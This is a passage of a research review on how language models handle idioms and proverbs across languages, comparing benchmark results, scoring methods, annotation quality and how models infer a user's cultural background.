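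Even a long explanation of a proverb may leave out some of what it conveys. In *Interlinear Translation of the Month #35*, Ambarita (2025) translates *Ndang dao tubis sian bonana*, a proverb of the Batak people of North Sumatra, word by word as "not far bamboo shoot from its parent plant". A second version gives the meaning, that a child's character is not far from the father's. Ambarita argues that neither version conveys the pride or criticism that speakers put into the proverb, or its link to Batak kinship. The bamboo clump stands for the kinship system, which joins a man's own clan, his wife's family and relatives through the clan's women. Bamboo is also part of Batak daily life, as food, building material and fencing.

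Translating into Indonesian raises a different difficulty, because the language has several possible equivalents for "The apple doesn't fall far from the tree". *BHASA* (2023), a set of language tests for Southeast Asia, gives "Water from the roof falls into the wastewater too". Ambarita gives another, about a barrel of honey that leaks honey. All of these proverbs are about children resembling their parents, but the one about honey is probably more flattering to a father.

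A word-for-word translation can also become a proverb in its new language. According to Omniglot's *Falling Apples*, the earliest known English use of the proverb about the apple not falling far from the tree is in an 1830 translation of a grammar by Rasmus Rask, who had quoted it as Icelandic. In the Icelandic version, the apple falls from an oak.

### The pull of the literal words

Translating an idiom literally sometimes reverses its meaning. An English speaker who says "it's all Greek to me" has understood nothing, but the same words in Greek suggest that the speaker can read the text perfectly well. Greeks instead say that it seems Chinese to them. The example comes from Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*.

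*G-IdiomAlign* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how often models make this kind of mistake. It matches idioms in nine languages by comparing their English glosses in Wiktionary, and keeps a pair only if each idiom is the other's closest match. A model then sees an idiom in one language and chooses its equivalent in another from four options. The wrong options are a literal translation, an idiom that shares a word with the literal translation, and an idiom with the opposite meaning. Guessing would score 25%.

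| Model | Into Chinese | Into English | Into other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 65% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 69% | 65% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 57% | 56% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 53% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 42% | 39% | 31% |
| Ministral 8B | 29% | 29% | 28% |

Literal translations were the most common wrong choice overall. Ye and colleagues say the problem is worst for low-resource target languages, but the "other" languages in the main test are German, Spanish, Finnish, French, Japanese, Polish and Portuguese, which have far more digital text than Kashmiri or Sundanese. Three language models also checked samples of the answer key from every language pair except Chinese–English and judged about 8% of the matches not to be equivalent, so even a perfect translator would lose some points.

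In a second test, the models had to produce the equivalent idiom themselves, with or without an English gloss of the original. Two people checked Qwen3 8B's answers, 189 under each condition. The gloss raised the number of correct idioms from 53 to 123 and cut literal translations from 60 to 6. Even with the gloss, another 30 answers had the right meaning but weren't idioms.

In automatic scoring of all the models, a gloss raised the scores of both Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Qwen3 8B by roughly seven percentage points. These gains may overstate how useful a gloss is, since the researchers had paired the idioms because their glosses were similar, and the gloss therefore pointed towards the expected idiom.

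Ordinary translation gives a model more freedom, since a good translation of a proverb doesn't have to be another proverb. In *Proverbs Run in Pairs*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested language models and dedicated translation systems on four language pairs, using proverbs both alone and in conversation. The language models generally did better, and translation worked well between languages with similar cultural backgrounds.

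Wang and colleagues also found that the usual automatic measures of translation quality are unreliable for proverbs. Marmonier and colleagues found a similar weakness in scoring systems that judge a translation without a reference version. They collected English sentences that contain an idiom, each with a literal and an idiomatic translation into one of nine languages. For "when pigs fly", for example, the idiomatic French version has hens growing teeth. For each scoring system they calculated

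preference ratio = average score of literal translations / average score of idiomatic translations

A ratio above 1 means that the system rates the literal versions as better. Most of the 21 systems did, especially the older and smaller ones. Only Gemma 4 31B and the two larger versions of MetricX-24-Hybrid, a scoring system from Google, consistently rated the idiomatic translations as better. Developers use such scores to filter examples and to choose among candidate translations, so a biased scorer can make translations more literal. The test covers only idioms with a clear equivalent, so it doesn't show how the systems would score the bamboo proverb, where a literal translation is defensible.

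### Producing a proverb that people use

The best evidence on whether a model can find a real equivalent comes from human graders. Hosseini and colleagues, whose tests on inventing Persian sayings appear above, also gave six models 200 English idioms and proverbs that have Persian equivalents. Native speakers graded the answers and accepted any real Persian expression with the right meaning.

| Model | Real and correct | Real but wrong | Invented or literal |
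|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60% | 9% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 12% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.5% | 7.5% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 9% | 76% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.5% | 1.5% | 94% |

All six models gave more invented or literal answers here than when they started from a plain Persian description of a meaning. For DeepSeek-R1, the share rose from 27% to 56%. The two tests use different expressions, so the comparison is rough, but a rise for every model suggests that the English wording made the task harder.

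Newer models appear to do much worse in WISDOMBRIDGE, the part of WISDOM that links proverbs across languages. Chafik and colleagues gave each model a proverb and a target language, and asked for a recognised saying that teaches the same lesson, not an invented one or a literal translation. GPT-5.4 matched the expected proverb exactly 1.4% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 1.2%, DeepSeek V4 Flash 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.9%. The three small open models scored between 0% and 0.3%. There were about 600 questions, so GPT-5.4 had around eight matches and Gemini seven.

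These figures are a poor guide to how many of the answers were good. One question required a French equivalent for a Chinese proverb about not accepting a reward one hasn't earned. The expected answer was *On n'a rien pour rien* ("you get nothing for nothing"). Gemini 3 Flash replied *On n'a rien sans rien*, which differs by one preposition and so isn't an exact match. Chafik and colleagues still present it as a success when they discuss examples.

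Spelling makes some questions nearly impossible to get right. One expected Portuguese answer uses *hum* and *Deos*, old spellings of *um* ("one") and *Deus* ("God"), so a model that wrote the same proverb in modern Portuguese would fail. Arabic dialects present the same problem because they have no fixed spelling. The answer key also contains only one answer per question, although a language may have several proverbs for the same lesson, as Indonesian does for the apple proverb.

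A more lenient automatic measure, which compares the meanings of the two texts, doesn't help much either. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.83 out of 1 and Mistral 7B scored 0.78, although Mistral had no exact matches. Native speakers graded the models' explanations of proverbs in WISDOMBASE, but not these answers. Until they do, GPT-4.1's 65% in Persian is a better guide to what models can do, at least in languages with plenty of text.

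### English in the middle

WISDOMBRIDGE links proverbs across languages through English. Native speakers matched each proverb to an English one with the same lesson, and the researchers then paired any two proverbs that shared an English match. This saves a lot of work because nobody has to compare Kashmiri with Catalan directly. But the test excludes any lesson that English speakers have no proverb for, even if a dozen other languages share it.

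Small differences in meaning can also add up when proverbs are matched through English. One pair consists of a Moroccan proverb saying that God will give much to those who are content with little, and a Portuguese one saying that people should be content with what God gives them. Both are about contentment, but only the Moroccan proverb mentions a reward for it.

The links depend partly on judgement. When second annotators repeated the matching for 100 proverbs in each of nine varieties, they agreed with the first 76% of the time on average, ranging from 59% for Mandarin to 97% for French. A pair of non-English proverbs involves two such links, so if disagreements on the two were independent, a second team would reproduce only about 58% of those pairs (0.76²).

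English is least useful as a link between closely related dialects. An Egyptian proverb and a Moroccan one in the collection use almost the same words to recommend asking someone with experience instead of a doctor. Chafik and colleagues suggest using Modern Standard Arabic as the link in future, which would keep more pairs like this one.

### Choosing the English equivalent of a Persian proverb

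A multiple-choice test avoids the problem of unexpected but valid answers. *MasalBench* has two tasks. In the contextual task, a model reads a two-line dialogue and chooses from four options what the second speaker meant by a Persian proverb. In the cross-cultural task, it reads a Persian proverb and chooses the closer of two English ones. These are the results for five of the eight models.

| Model | Meaning in a dialogue (four options) | English equivalent (two options) |
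|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 93% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 94% | 70% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92% | 65% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91% | 65% |

The uncorrected scores understate the difference, because guessing would score 25% on the first task and 50% on the second. After the correction for guessing used earlier for the dialogue test, DeepSeek V3.1 scores 0.92 on the first task and 0.41 on the second, and Llama 4 Scout scores 0.87 and 0.29.

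One question uses the proverb "Where there is no meat, the beetroot is a champion". The correct answer is "In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king", and the wrong one is "One man's meat is another man's poison". A model that matches words will choose the wrong answer because it also mentions meat. The designers asked for wrong answers that looked or sounded similar, so the low scores probably reflect the same reliance on surface wording as in Ye and colleagues' test.

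Culture may not be the whole explanation. The contextual task includes a dialogue, which often reveals the meaning, while the cross-cultural task shows the proverb alone. A fairer comparison would use the same dialogue in both. The researchers also limited replies to five tokens (words or pieces of words), too few for a written explanation before the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed both English proverbs for every question, so the answer key started from one model's judgment, although the researchers, who are native Persian speakers, checked its choices.

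### The same lesson in the wrong tone

Two proverbs with the same lesson can suit different occasions. Ambarita's sources for the Batak bamboo proverb include a book on traditional sayings at weddings, and Ambarita notes that speakers often use it with pride. The apple proverb can easily sound like criticism. In USC Digital Folklore Archives' *The Apple Doesn’t Fall Far from the Tree*, a Swedish student remembers her father always saying it "when I did stupid stuff". If an agent substituted the apple proverb when translating a Batak wedding speech, some English guests might hear it as criticism of the groom's father.

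A Japanese equivalent shifts attention to the parent. In USC Digital Folklore Archives' *A child is a parent's mirror*, the student who contributed the proverb thought it could be good or bad, since a nasty child suggests a nasty parent and a polite child a polite one. Quoting it to a teenager who has misbehaved could therefore insult the teenager's mother.

The French answer that Gemini nearly matched has a similar problem. According to Chafik and colleagues themselves, the Chinese proverb means that people who have done nothing for others shouldn't accept gifts. The French one means that nothing comes without effort or cost. A guest could quote the Chinese proverb to decline a present politely, but replying "you get nothing for nothing" would suggest that the guest suspects the host of wanting something in return.

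Ye and colleagues use the term partial equivalence for two idioms that are close in meaning but differ in tone, intensity or use. In the samples that language models checked, about 24% of the pairs were partially equivalent. The multiple-choice test still counts them as correct answers. That is reasonable when the other options are worse, but the test gives no credit to a model that can detect the difference.

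Proverbs that share an image can also have different lessons. In a Malay proverb, people who want to bend bamboo should start with the shoot, meaning that children should be educated early. The other bamboo proverb is about how much children resemble their parents.

Some expressions have no good equivalent in the target language. *MasalBench* found English equivalents of Persian proverbs relatively rare and left out the proverbs that had none. The other tests of equivalents described here also include only expressions with a match in the target language, so none of them shows whether a model would recognise when no equivalent exists. In that case, the model could translate the expression literally, as an example in *MasalBench*'s instructions shows. Javad asks whether Amir really stole something, and Sirvan replies that Amir "hasn't eaten the stew, yet his mouth is burned". English has no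 obvious proverb for an innocent person who gets the blame, but most English readers would understand the literal translation after Javad's question.

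## What the test scores do and do not measure

The same score on two multiple-choice tests can reflect different amounts of knowledge. Suppose a model gets 70% right and guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. By the correction for guessing used earlier, it knew 40% of the answers if each question had two options, and 60% if each had four. On MIDAS, where a model must find the right option three times out of three to get a question right, it knew nearly all of the 70%.

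Some wrong options are easy to rule out, so guesses aren't always random, either. For their test of Arabic idioms and proverbs, Attia and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the wrong explanations, and a native speaker rated 100 of them from 0 (implausible) to 2 (wrong but believable). The averages were 1.72 for idioms and 1.68 for proverbs, so most of the explanations were believable. One of the weaker ones described a house as empty and then as full of people, so a model could reject it without knowing the idiom.

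The researchers also had GPT-4.1 write subtler wrong explanations by changing one element of the correct one, such as who does something to whom. This raised the average similarity between wrong and right explanations from 0.66 to 0.92, where 1 is identical, but accuracy stayed at about 86% on proverbs and rose from 76.3% to 78.5% on idioms. Making wrong answers more similar to the right one evidently doesn't always make a test harder.

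### The position of the right answer

*ProverbEval* (Azime, Tonja and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on proverbs in English and four Ethiopian languages (Amharic, Tigrinya, Afaan Oromo and Ge'ez). Each model chose a proverb's meaning from four options. The researchers ran the test with the options shuffled, with the right answer always first, and with the right answer always last. These are some of the results for Amharic proverbs with explanations in Amharic.

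| Model | Shuffled | Always first | Always last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27% | 59% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35% | 65% | 19% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 51% | 29% |
| Aya-101 | 51% | 62% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 52% | 50% |

A model that always chose the first option would score 25% with the options shuffled, 100% if the correct answer always came first, and 0% if it never did. Llama 3 8B strongly favoured the first option, and its English scores ranged from 89% to 24% depending on where the correct answer was placed. Shuffling makes the average score fair, but it doesn't show how many answers came from this habit. The strict rule in MIDAS gives a better indication of that.

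### When none of the answers is right

An ordinary multiple-choice test always contains a right answer. Mensa, Zane and colleagues (2025), in *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*, took it away. They gave 13 models the beginnings of 100 common Italian proverbs, each with four false endings and a fifth option, "None of the other answers", which was always correct. For the Italian version of "Don't look a gift horse in the mouth", the false endings were:

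- don't look at the jug (*brocca*, which sounds like *bocca*, "mouth");
- don't inspect its jaws;
- do look in its mouth;
- put the saddle on.

The researchers also ran the test with the true ending as an extra option, and had the models complete the proverbs without any options.

| Model | True ending missing | True ending offered | No options |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 86% | 98% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 73% | 99% | 96% |
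| GPT-4o | 64% | 92% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Grok 3 | 26% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6% | 75% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4% | 48% | 67% |

Eleven of the 13 models did better when they could choose the true ending from a list than when they had to supply it themselves. They had trouble choosing only when the true ending was missing from the list, so choosing was not hard in itself, despite the paper's title.

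Mensa and colleagues conclude that the models rely on memorised patterns more than on understanding. The test is poorly suited to showing this, because the right answer depends on remembering the exact words. Somebody who understood the proverb about the gift horse but remembered it loosely would probably choose the jaws instead of the mouth. The models mostly made this kind of mistake, and 87% of o3's errors were literal synonyms of the true ending. On "All that glitters is not gold", DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that none of the options had the right verb, then accepted a near-synonym. This was an error because the task required an exact completion, but it would be sensible in conversation, where people often misquote proverbs and still expect an answer.

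Other errors were real gaps in knowledge. Qwen 3 incorrectly recalled the Italian proverb "far from the eyes, far from the heart" as "near to the heart", and chose the matching option. The test design also leaves some doubt about the cause of the errors. The synonym was always option B and the correct answer, "none", was always option E. A model that answered "none" every time would therefore have scored 100%, and a bias towards certain letters or against answering "none" would look the same as a failure to recognise the proverb.

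### Changing the question

Attia and colleagues made a smaller change, keeping the two explanations for each Arabic expression but asking for the incorrect one. With two options, this is logically the same question, since identifying the right explanation also identifies the wrong one. Average accuracy nevertheless fell from 76.3% to 71.0% on the Egyptian idioms and from 86.6% to 82.7% on the proverbs. After the correction for guessing, it fell from 53% to 42% on the idioms and from 73% to 65% on the proverbs.

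The ranking of the models also changed, as GPT-4o scored below the two Claude models on the ordinary question but above them on the reversed one. Few users will ask an agent which of two explanations is wrong, so the reversed test is mainly useful as a check on the original score. A difference of a few points between two models may depend on how the researchers phrased the question.

Scores also depend on the language of the instructions. When Azime and colleagues replaced English instructions with instructions in the proverb's own language, Llama 3 70B's average over the four Ethiopian languages fell from 41% to 27%, close to chance. They conclude that instructions in the proverb's language lower accuracy, but five of the seven models did slightly better with them in Amharic.

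GPT-4o's score on Ge'ez proverbs fell from 24% to 0.1%, far below the 25% that blind guessing would give. For the open models, Azime and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the four letters, which always produces an answer. They didn't have access to GPT-4o's probabilities, so they used a program to find the chosen letter in its written reply, and the program probably failed to find it. They warn that scores from the two methods are not directly comparable. The same caution applies to the gap between open and proprietary models in the Egyptian study, because Attia and colleagues scored the two groups in these different ways.

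Changing the task can reverse a ranking. In English, Llama 3 70B chose the right meaning for 72% of the proverbs and the much smaller LLaMAX3 8B for 43%. When the models had to produce a proverb from its description, LLaMAX3 scored 31 out of 100 and Llama 22, on a measure of how many short strings of letters a reply shares with the expected proverb. A likely reason is that LLaMAX3 had some training in following requests and this version of Llama had none. A person talking to an agent needs it to know proverbs and to follow requests, but only the first test comes close to measuring knowledge of proverbs alone.

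### Marking answers in the model's own words

Free-form answers are closer to conversation but much harder to mark. The oldest automatic method counts the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference. Suppose the reference for the water-sellers proverb is "Don't try to outsmart the experts". This method would score the wrong answer "Don't try to undercut the experts" above the correct answer "It's foolish to lecture people who know more than you", because the first shares nearly every word with the reference and the second shares almost none.

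BERTScore, a newer method, compares meanings instead of spellings. It uses a language model to turn each word, in its context, into a list of numbers, then calculates the score from those lists.

1. For each word in the answer, find the most similar word in the reference, and average these similarities. Call the result P.
2. Do the same for each word in the reference, looking for its closest match in the answer. Call the result R.
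3. Combine the two as 2PR / (P + R).

BERTScore gives credit for synonyms, but it also gives a high score to almost any two fluent sentences on related subjects. In the WISDOM test, seven models explained proverbs in English. Chafik and colleagues found BERTScores between 0.83 and 0.87, while native speakers' ratings of the same models ranged from 0.24 to 0.79.

BERTScore ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human ratings. It reversed the top two and also the bottom two, but placed the other three correctly. However, its scores for a useful model and a useless one differed only slightly, and it was much worse at comparing varieties of Arabic.

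| Variety | BERTScore | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 0.854 | 0.65 |
| Classical Arabic | 0.854 | 0.62 |
| Emirati Arabic | 0.854 | 0.27 |
| Mauritanian Arabic | 0.852 | 0.22 |

A difference of 0.4 is too large to dismiss, even with only about ten rated proverbs per variety. A reader who saw only the first column would miss it and conclude that the models explained all four equally well.

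Human ratings don't measure understanding alone, either. The raters in WISDOM also penalised filler such as "This proverb means" and any repetition of the proverb. On their scale, an explanation with the right basic meaning could drop to 3 out of 5 for padding, so some of the small models' low scores must reflect how badly they followed instructions.

### Models as judges

Many researchers now use a language model for marking. This works far better than counting words, provided that the model has the correct answer. To test this, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rate sentences from 1 to 3 for how well they conveyed an idiom's meaning, and compared its ratings with people's. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if GPT-4o and the people always agree on which of two sentences is better, and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

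| What GPT-4o rated | Idiom's meaning supplied | Meaning not supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Example sentences using the idiom | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| English translations of sentences with the idiom | 0.62 | 0.40 |

When GPT-4o was not given an idiom's meaning, its ratings of the example sentences were almost useless. It did better on translations, probably because the original sentence gave it context. The idioms were Korean and Turkish ones that the tested models had already got wrong, so the judge may have needed less help with familiar ones. A newer judge would also interpret more idioms correctly. But the expressions that most need testing are the ones that models handle worst, and a judge without a reference is likely to get the same ones wrong as the model it is marking.

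An automated judge can score answers too high even when it has the reference answer. Attia and colleagues gave a judge the correct explanation of each Egyptian idiom and compared its scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, with a person's for 220 answers. The scores were identical in 62% of cases. Where they differed, the judge's score was higher about three times out of four.

### Test questions written by models

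Models write much of the test material too, and how well they do it depends on the language. Almheiri and colleagues had GPT-5 draft the dialogues and answer options for MIDI. In Emirati Arabic, Minangkabau and Yoruba, the drafts were almost unusable, and the annotators rewrote nearly everything.

A model that can't write a believable Yoruba conversation around an idiom would presumably have trouble holding one too. MIDI's scores don't reflect this, because they measure only whether models can choose an idiom's meaning.

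The rewriting also makes the languages harder to compare. People wrote the Yoruba dialogues almost from scratch, while the dialogues in other languages are corrected machine text, which may be tidier and more explicit than what a person would type. Almheiri and colleagues acknowledge that the dialogues probably have less variety than real conversation.

Models might also score higher on questions that a model from the same family helped write. GPT-4.1 wrote the wrong explanations for the Egyptian idioms, yet the Claude models were better than the GPT models at rejecting them. For MIDAS, GPT-4o edited the Chinese definitions and translated the Arabic ones, but DeepSeek-V3 still beat it in both languages. These comparisons rule out a large advantage, though a small one is still possible.

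### Old books and questions seen before

Kinayat, the set of Egyptian idioms, comes from a book published in 1949, and Attia and colleagues acknowledge that some of the idioms may be out of date. They left out the less familiar ones when they tested whether models could use idioms, but not in the main test of understanding. If young Egyptians wouldn't recognise an idiom either, a model's failure on it is weak evidence of how well the model would converse with them.

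The Egyptian set leaves out idioms that the researchers found offensive, and Azime and colleagues removed every proverb that reinforced gender stereotypes or racial inequality. These exclusions are understandable in a public dataset, but people quote such proverbs, sometimes to complain about having heard them, and an agent that didn't recognise one could easily side with the wrong person.

A model may have already seen published sayings in training, a problem called contamination. This may have happened with proverbs in Ge'ez. No community speaks Ge'ez as a first language today, and little of the web is written in it. Yet Aya-101 picked the right Amharic explanation for 75% of the Ge'ez proverbs and only 48% of the Amharic ones. Azime and colleagues point out that the Ge'ez proverbs are short, predictable and mostly biblical, and that they all come from a single collection, which makes it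 more likely that the models had trained on them.

A model can fairly learn a proverb from its training data, since people learn proverbs from other people. Its score becomes misleading if it has learned the test's own explanation of the proverb, or the question itself. To prevent this, Almheiri and colleagues had native speakers write new sentences for MIDI, which protects the results for models trained before MIDI came out. The researchers have since put the dataset online, so the makers of later models may have trained on it, deliberately or not.

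### A few annotators and a whole country

Very few people produced most of these answer keys. Fourteen native speakers built and checked WISDOM's nearly 40,000 entries, with one person initially responsible for each entry. Two of the three people who labelled the attitudes of the Egyptian idioms also co-wrote the study.

The speed of the work can be as much of a problem as the number of workers. According to Kim and colleagues, preparing and checking the MIDAS data took 11 hours for 8,051 Arabic idioms, 9 hours for 10,097 German idioms and 5 hours for 13,579 Turkish idioms. That is about five seconds per idiom in Arabic, three in German and just over one in Turkish. Programs did part of the work, and most of the definitions came from reputable dictionaries. Still, nobody can check a definition in one second, so the claim that native speakers verified the data needs to be taken loosely.

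With so few annotators, one person's upbringing can determine what counts as the correct answer for a whole country. A grandmother in a village and a student in the capital may understand a proverb's meaning or tone differently, but the answer key records only one interpretation. Tests that sort sayings by country make this worse, because sayings cross borders easily. When Attia and colleagues broke down their results on Arabic proverbs by country, the models did best on proverbs from the Emirates, Libya and Oman, and on those in Modern Standard Arabic, while Egypt ranked only in the middle. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the amount of text available. One explanation they offer is that many of the proverbs are shared by several Arab countries, so a proverb labelled Emirati may also be widely used elsewhere in the region.

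The country results also shifted when the researchers changed how they generated the wrong answers. Such shifts are unsurprising because the test has 198 proverbs from 20 varieties, or about ten each. If a model gets seven out of ten right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

### Testing a real conversation

A better test would use real messages, with the senders' consent, and keep their misspellings, half-remembered proverbs and mixed languages. About 13% of the English conversations that Jhamtani and colleagues studied contained figurative language. At that rate, finding 400 such conversations would mean reading about 3,000. A score of 70% on 400 conversations would be uncertain by about 5 points either way. Comparing ten dialects with the same precision would take 400 conversations for each.

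The model would then write a reply instead of choosing a meaning. Several native speakers of different ages and from different places would rate each reply without knowing which model wrote it. They would judge whether it responded to what the person meant and whether its tone was right for the two people involved. The researchers would publish the raters' disagreements. The raters would also score replies written by people, because a model that scores 80% is close to human performance if people score 82%, but far below it if they score 99%.

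Some of the messages should use familiar phrases literally, about as often as people do in life, so that a model can't do well by treating every such phrase as an idiom. Others should contain sayings that only the sender's family uses. A good reply to those might be a question, which would earn no credit on any multiple-choice test. Each conversation should also have a second version in plain words, like those Jhamtani and colleagues used, to show whether the figure of speech caused the model's errors.

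Such a test would be expensive, and private messages are hard to share. The researchers would also have to keep some of the messages secret, or later models might train on them.

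## Supplying cultural knowledge in the prompt

Developers can give a model cultural knowledge without retraining it by adding that knowledge to the prompt. Jhamtani and colleagues tried an early version of this, replacing idioms with dictionary definitions. Later methods mostly keep the user's words and put the definition beside them. This preserves the speaker's image and lets the model disregard the definition if the speaker meant the words literally.

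The full process has five steps. A large model may do several at once, but separating them helps a developer find which step caused a bad reply.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the conventions | The conversation so far | A guess about whose usage applies | The guess is wrong, or the model doesn't act on it |
| Detect the expression | The user's message | The phrase, marked as figurative or literal | The detector overlooks a saying or flags a literal phrase |
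| Fetch knowledge | The phrase | A gloss or an example of its use | The saying isn't in the collection, or the search returns a similar one |
| Add it to the prompt | The gloss and the message | A longer prompt | A wrong gloss misleads the model |
| Answer | The longer prompt | A reply | The model defines the saying and ignores the user's problem |

Suppose the trainee from the Egyptian bakery writes to an agent in English. The owner has said not to sell water in the water-sellers' quarter, and the trainee asks the agent whether she is worried about the new bakery across the road. Earlier in the conversation, the trainee gave their wages in Egyptian pounds.

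The currency suggests that Egyptian usage applies, even though the message is in English. The agent then picks out the phrase about selling water, which is odd advice for a baker, and converts it to the Arabic wording found in collections of proverbs. The right entry defines it as "don't try to outsmart the experts". But a search for similar meanings might return "carry coals to Newcastle", an English idiom about taking something to a place that already has plenty, and that definition would confirm the trainee's mistake. With the right definition in its prompt, the agent can reply that the owner probably wasn't talking about competition, and ask if the trainee had been giving advice to the more experienced bakers. A paragraph on the history of water-selling would be accurate but wouldn't help much.

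### Working out which conventions apply

The best test of the first step uses units of measurement and currency, not figures of speech. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests whether models use the units that suit the user. The researchers chose units because most countries have a standard one, which makes an answer clearly right or wrong. In their dataset, CAPRI (Cultural and Pragmatic Response Inference), a user might ask for the temperature on a thermometer in a picture. The reply should be "104 °F" for an American and "40 °C" for a French person.

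The researchers wrote several versions of each conversation for ten countries. Some versions contain no clue to the user's background. Others contain one or two hints, such as a purchase from the French retailer Fnac or a phone number in the French format. In one version, the user names their country. The models had to name the user's country and, as a separate task, answer the question in a way that suited the user.

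With one hint, the models named the right country about 80% of the time, and with two they were almost always right. Their choice of units improved much more slowly and still lagged even when the country was obvious. The models included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, and open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, so stronger models may do better.

Miao and colleagues use a formula to describe what a model should do. Leaving out the picture, it is

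P(y | X) = Σ_B P(y | X, B) × P(B | X)

X is the conversation, B is a possible background and y is a possible answer. P(B | X) is how likely each background is, given the conversation. P(y | X, B) is how likely the model is to give the answer y if the user has background B. The formula multiplies these two probabilities for each background and adds the results.

Suppose a mention of Fnac makes a model 80% sure that the user is French, with a 20% chance that they are American. If the model would use Celsius 99% of the time for a French user and 5% of the time for an American, the probability that it uses Celsius is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 0.80. If it instead uses Celsius 60% of the time for both, the probability is 0.60 however sure it is that the user is French. CAPRI detected roughly this second problem: the model can work out the user's background, but its answer barely depends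 on it.

Telling the models to infer the user's background before answering raised their scores on units to about the level of their scores on countries, or higher. This largely closed the gap in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the largest Qwen and Gemma models, but the gap remained much larger in smaller models from the same families. The ordinary prompt had already asked for an answer that suited the user, so the larger models must have needed an explicit instruction to infer the user's background first.

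Some of the gap may not be cultural. A model that always used metric units and dollars would be right about 74% of the time, going by the dataset's counts, because most of the ten countries use the metric system. Without hints, the models scored 30% to 60%, even though Miao and colleagues report that the models mostly answered in metric units. Some replies may have contained no recognisable unit, and the longer instructions may have fixed that too.

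CAPRI also has questions without a single right answer, such as whether a picture shows afternoon or evening, and these are a little closer to figurative language. Adding two hints about the user's country changed 7.9% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's answers and 5.6% of Qwen3-VL 32B's. Oddly, stating the country directly changed only 2.6% of Qwen's answers. Nobody knows how often the answers should change, so these figures measure sensitivity to culture, not accuracy.

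### Whether an agent should act on its guess

The main argument for adapting to a user's likely culture is that an agent that doesn't adapt is still guessing about the user. When Miao and colleagues gave the models no clues, the most common response was to decline to name a country, but the country they named most often was the United States. Qwen3-VL 32B named it 94% of the time, and Gemini gave every price in dollars. When an agent reads every saying by its default conventions, people whose usage differs have to explain themselves repeatedly.

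However, a guess about culture can easily become a stereotype, and many people belong to more than one culture. The bakery trainee might have grown up in Manchester with Egyptian parents, and want oven temperatures explained the British way and proverbs the Egyptian way. Assigning this user to one country would make some answers worse. Asking which community each expression comes from is safer, since the answer can change from one sentence to the next. A wrong guess about a proverb is also harder to spot than a wrong unit, because a user who expects Celsius will notice "104 °F" but may believe a plausible misreading of a proverb.

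An agent can also rely too much on a person's background to explain their life. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,300 social-media posts about distress, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, none of which mentioned the writer's ethnicity, religion, immigration status or similar identities. They added a sentence such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White" to the start of each post and compared six models' replies.

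Some models attributed the writer's distress to the added identity. On one of the two collections of posts, Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in 8.7% of replies when the identity was a marginalised one, such as Black, trans or Muslim, and in 0.3% when it was a majority one. Qwen3.5 9B's figures were almost the same, while Phi-4-mini rarely did it. The rate was highest for immigrants, whose immigration status was blamed in 34% of Gemini's replies on that collection. In one post, the writer was worried about rent, a relationship and recent surgery. The reply mentioned "financial worries" when the writer was White, but "your immigration status" instead when the writer was an immigrant.

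The models almost never treated "I'm White" as a cause, although a reader could reasonably assume that people mention being White for a reason, just as they could for people who mention being an immigrant. Ordinary safety checks would not have revealed the problem, because the models recognised suicide risk and offered crisis resources about equally often whatever the identity.

The users in this experiment stated their identity. An agent that had only inferred it from a shop or a phone number would have even less reason to base an explanation on it. Averaged over the six models, a detailed prompt developed with a clinician cut the share of replies that blamed a marginalised identity from 1.9% to 0.3% on one collection and from 3.6% to 0.8% on the other. The prompt also made the models mention identity less in general, which could be a loss for people whose background is part of the problem.

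A sensible rule for figurative speech is to use a guess about the user's culture only to interpret words the user has written. If a user writes in English that their heart is crying, knowing the Bambara expression may help the agent recognise how long they have been suffering. But the agent has no grounds to assume that someone would express distress this way just because they come from Mali. When the guess changes the answer, the agent can state the guess ("if this is the Egyptian saying, it means...") and let the user correct it.

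### Finding the expression

*IdiomX* (Sharara and Abi Akl, 2026) uses separate small, specialised models for detection and search. Its dataset has over 190,000 example sentences for more than 12,000 idioms, with meanings in English, Arabic and French. The best detector, a version of RoBERTa, correctly labelled 92.6% of sentences as idiomatic or literal.

A much simpler program that looks only at which words a sentence contains, not their order, scored 86.5%. Since half of the sentences were literal, guessing would have scored about 50%. The idiomatic and literal sentences therefore probably differ in vocabulary, perhaps because GPT-4-class models wrote many of them. Real messages may not contain such clues.

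The detector made some real mistakes, such as classing a miner's hope to "strike gold" as figurative with more than 99.9% confidence. Other apparent mistakes look like errors in the answer key, which classes "she opened the world like an oyster" as literal.

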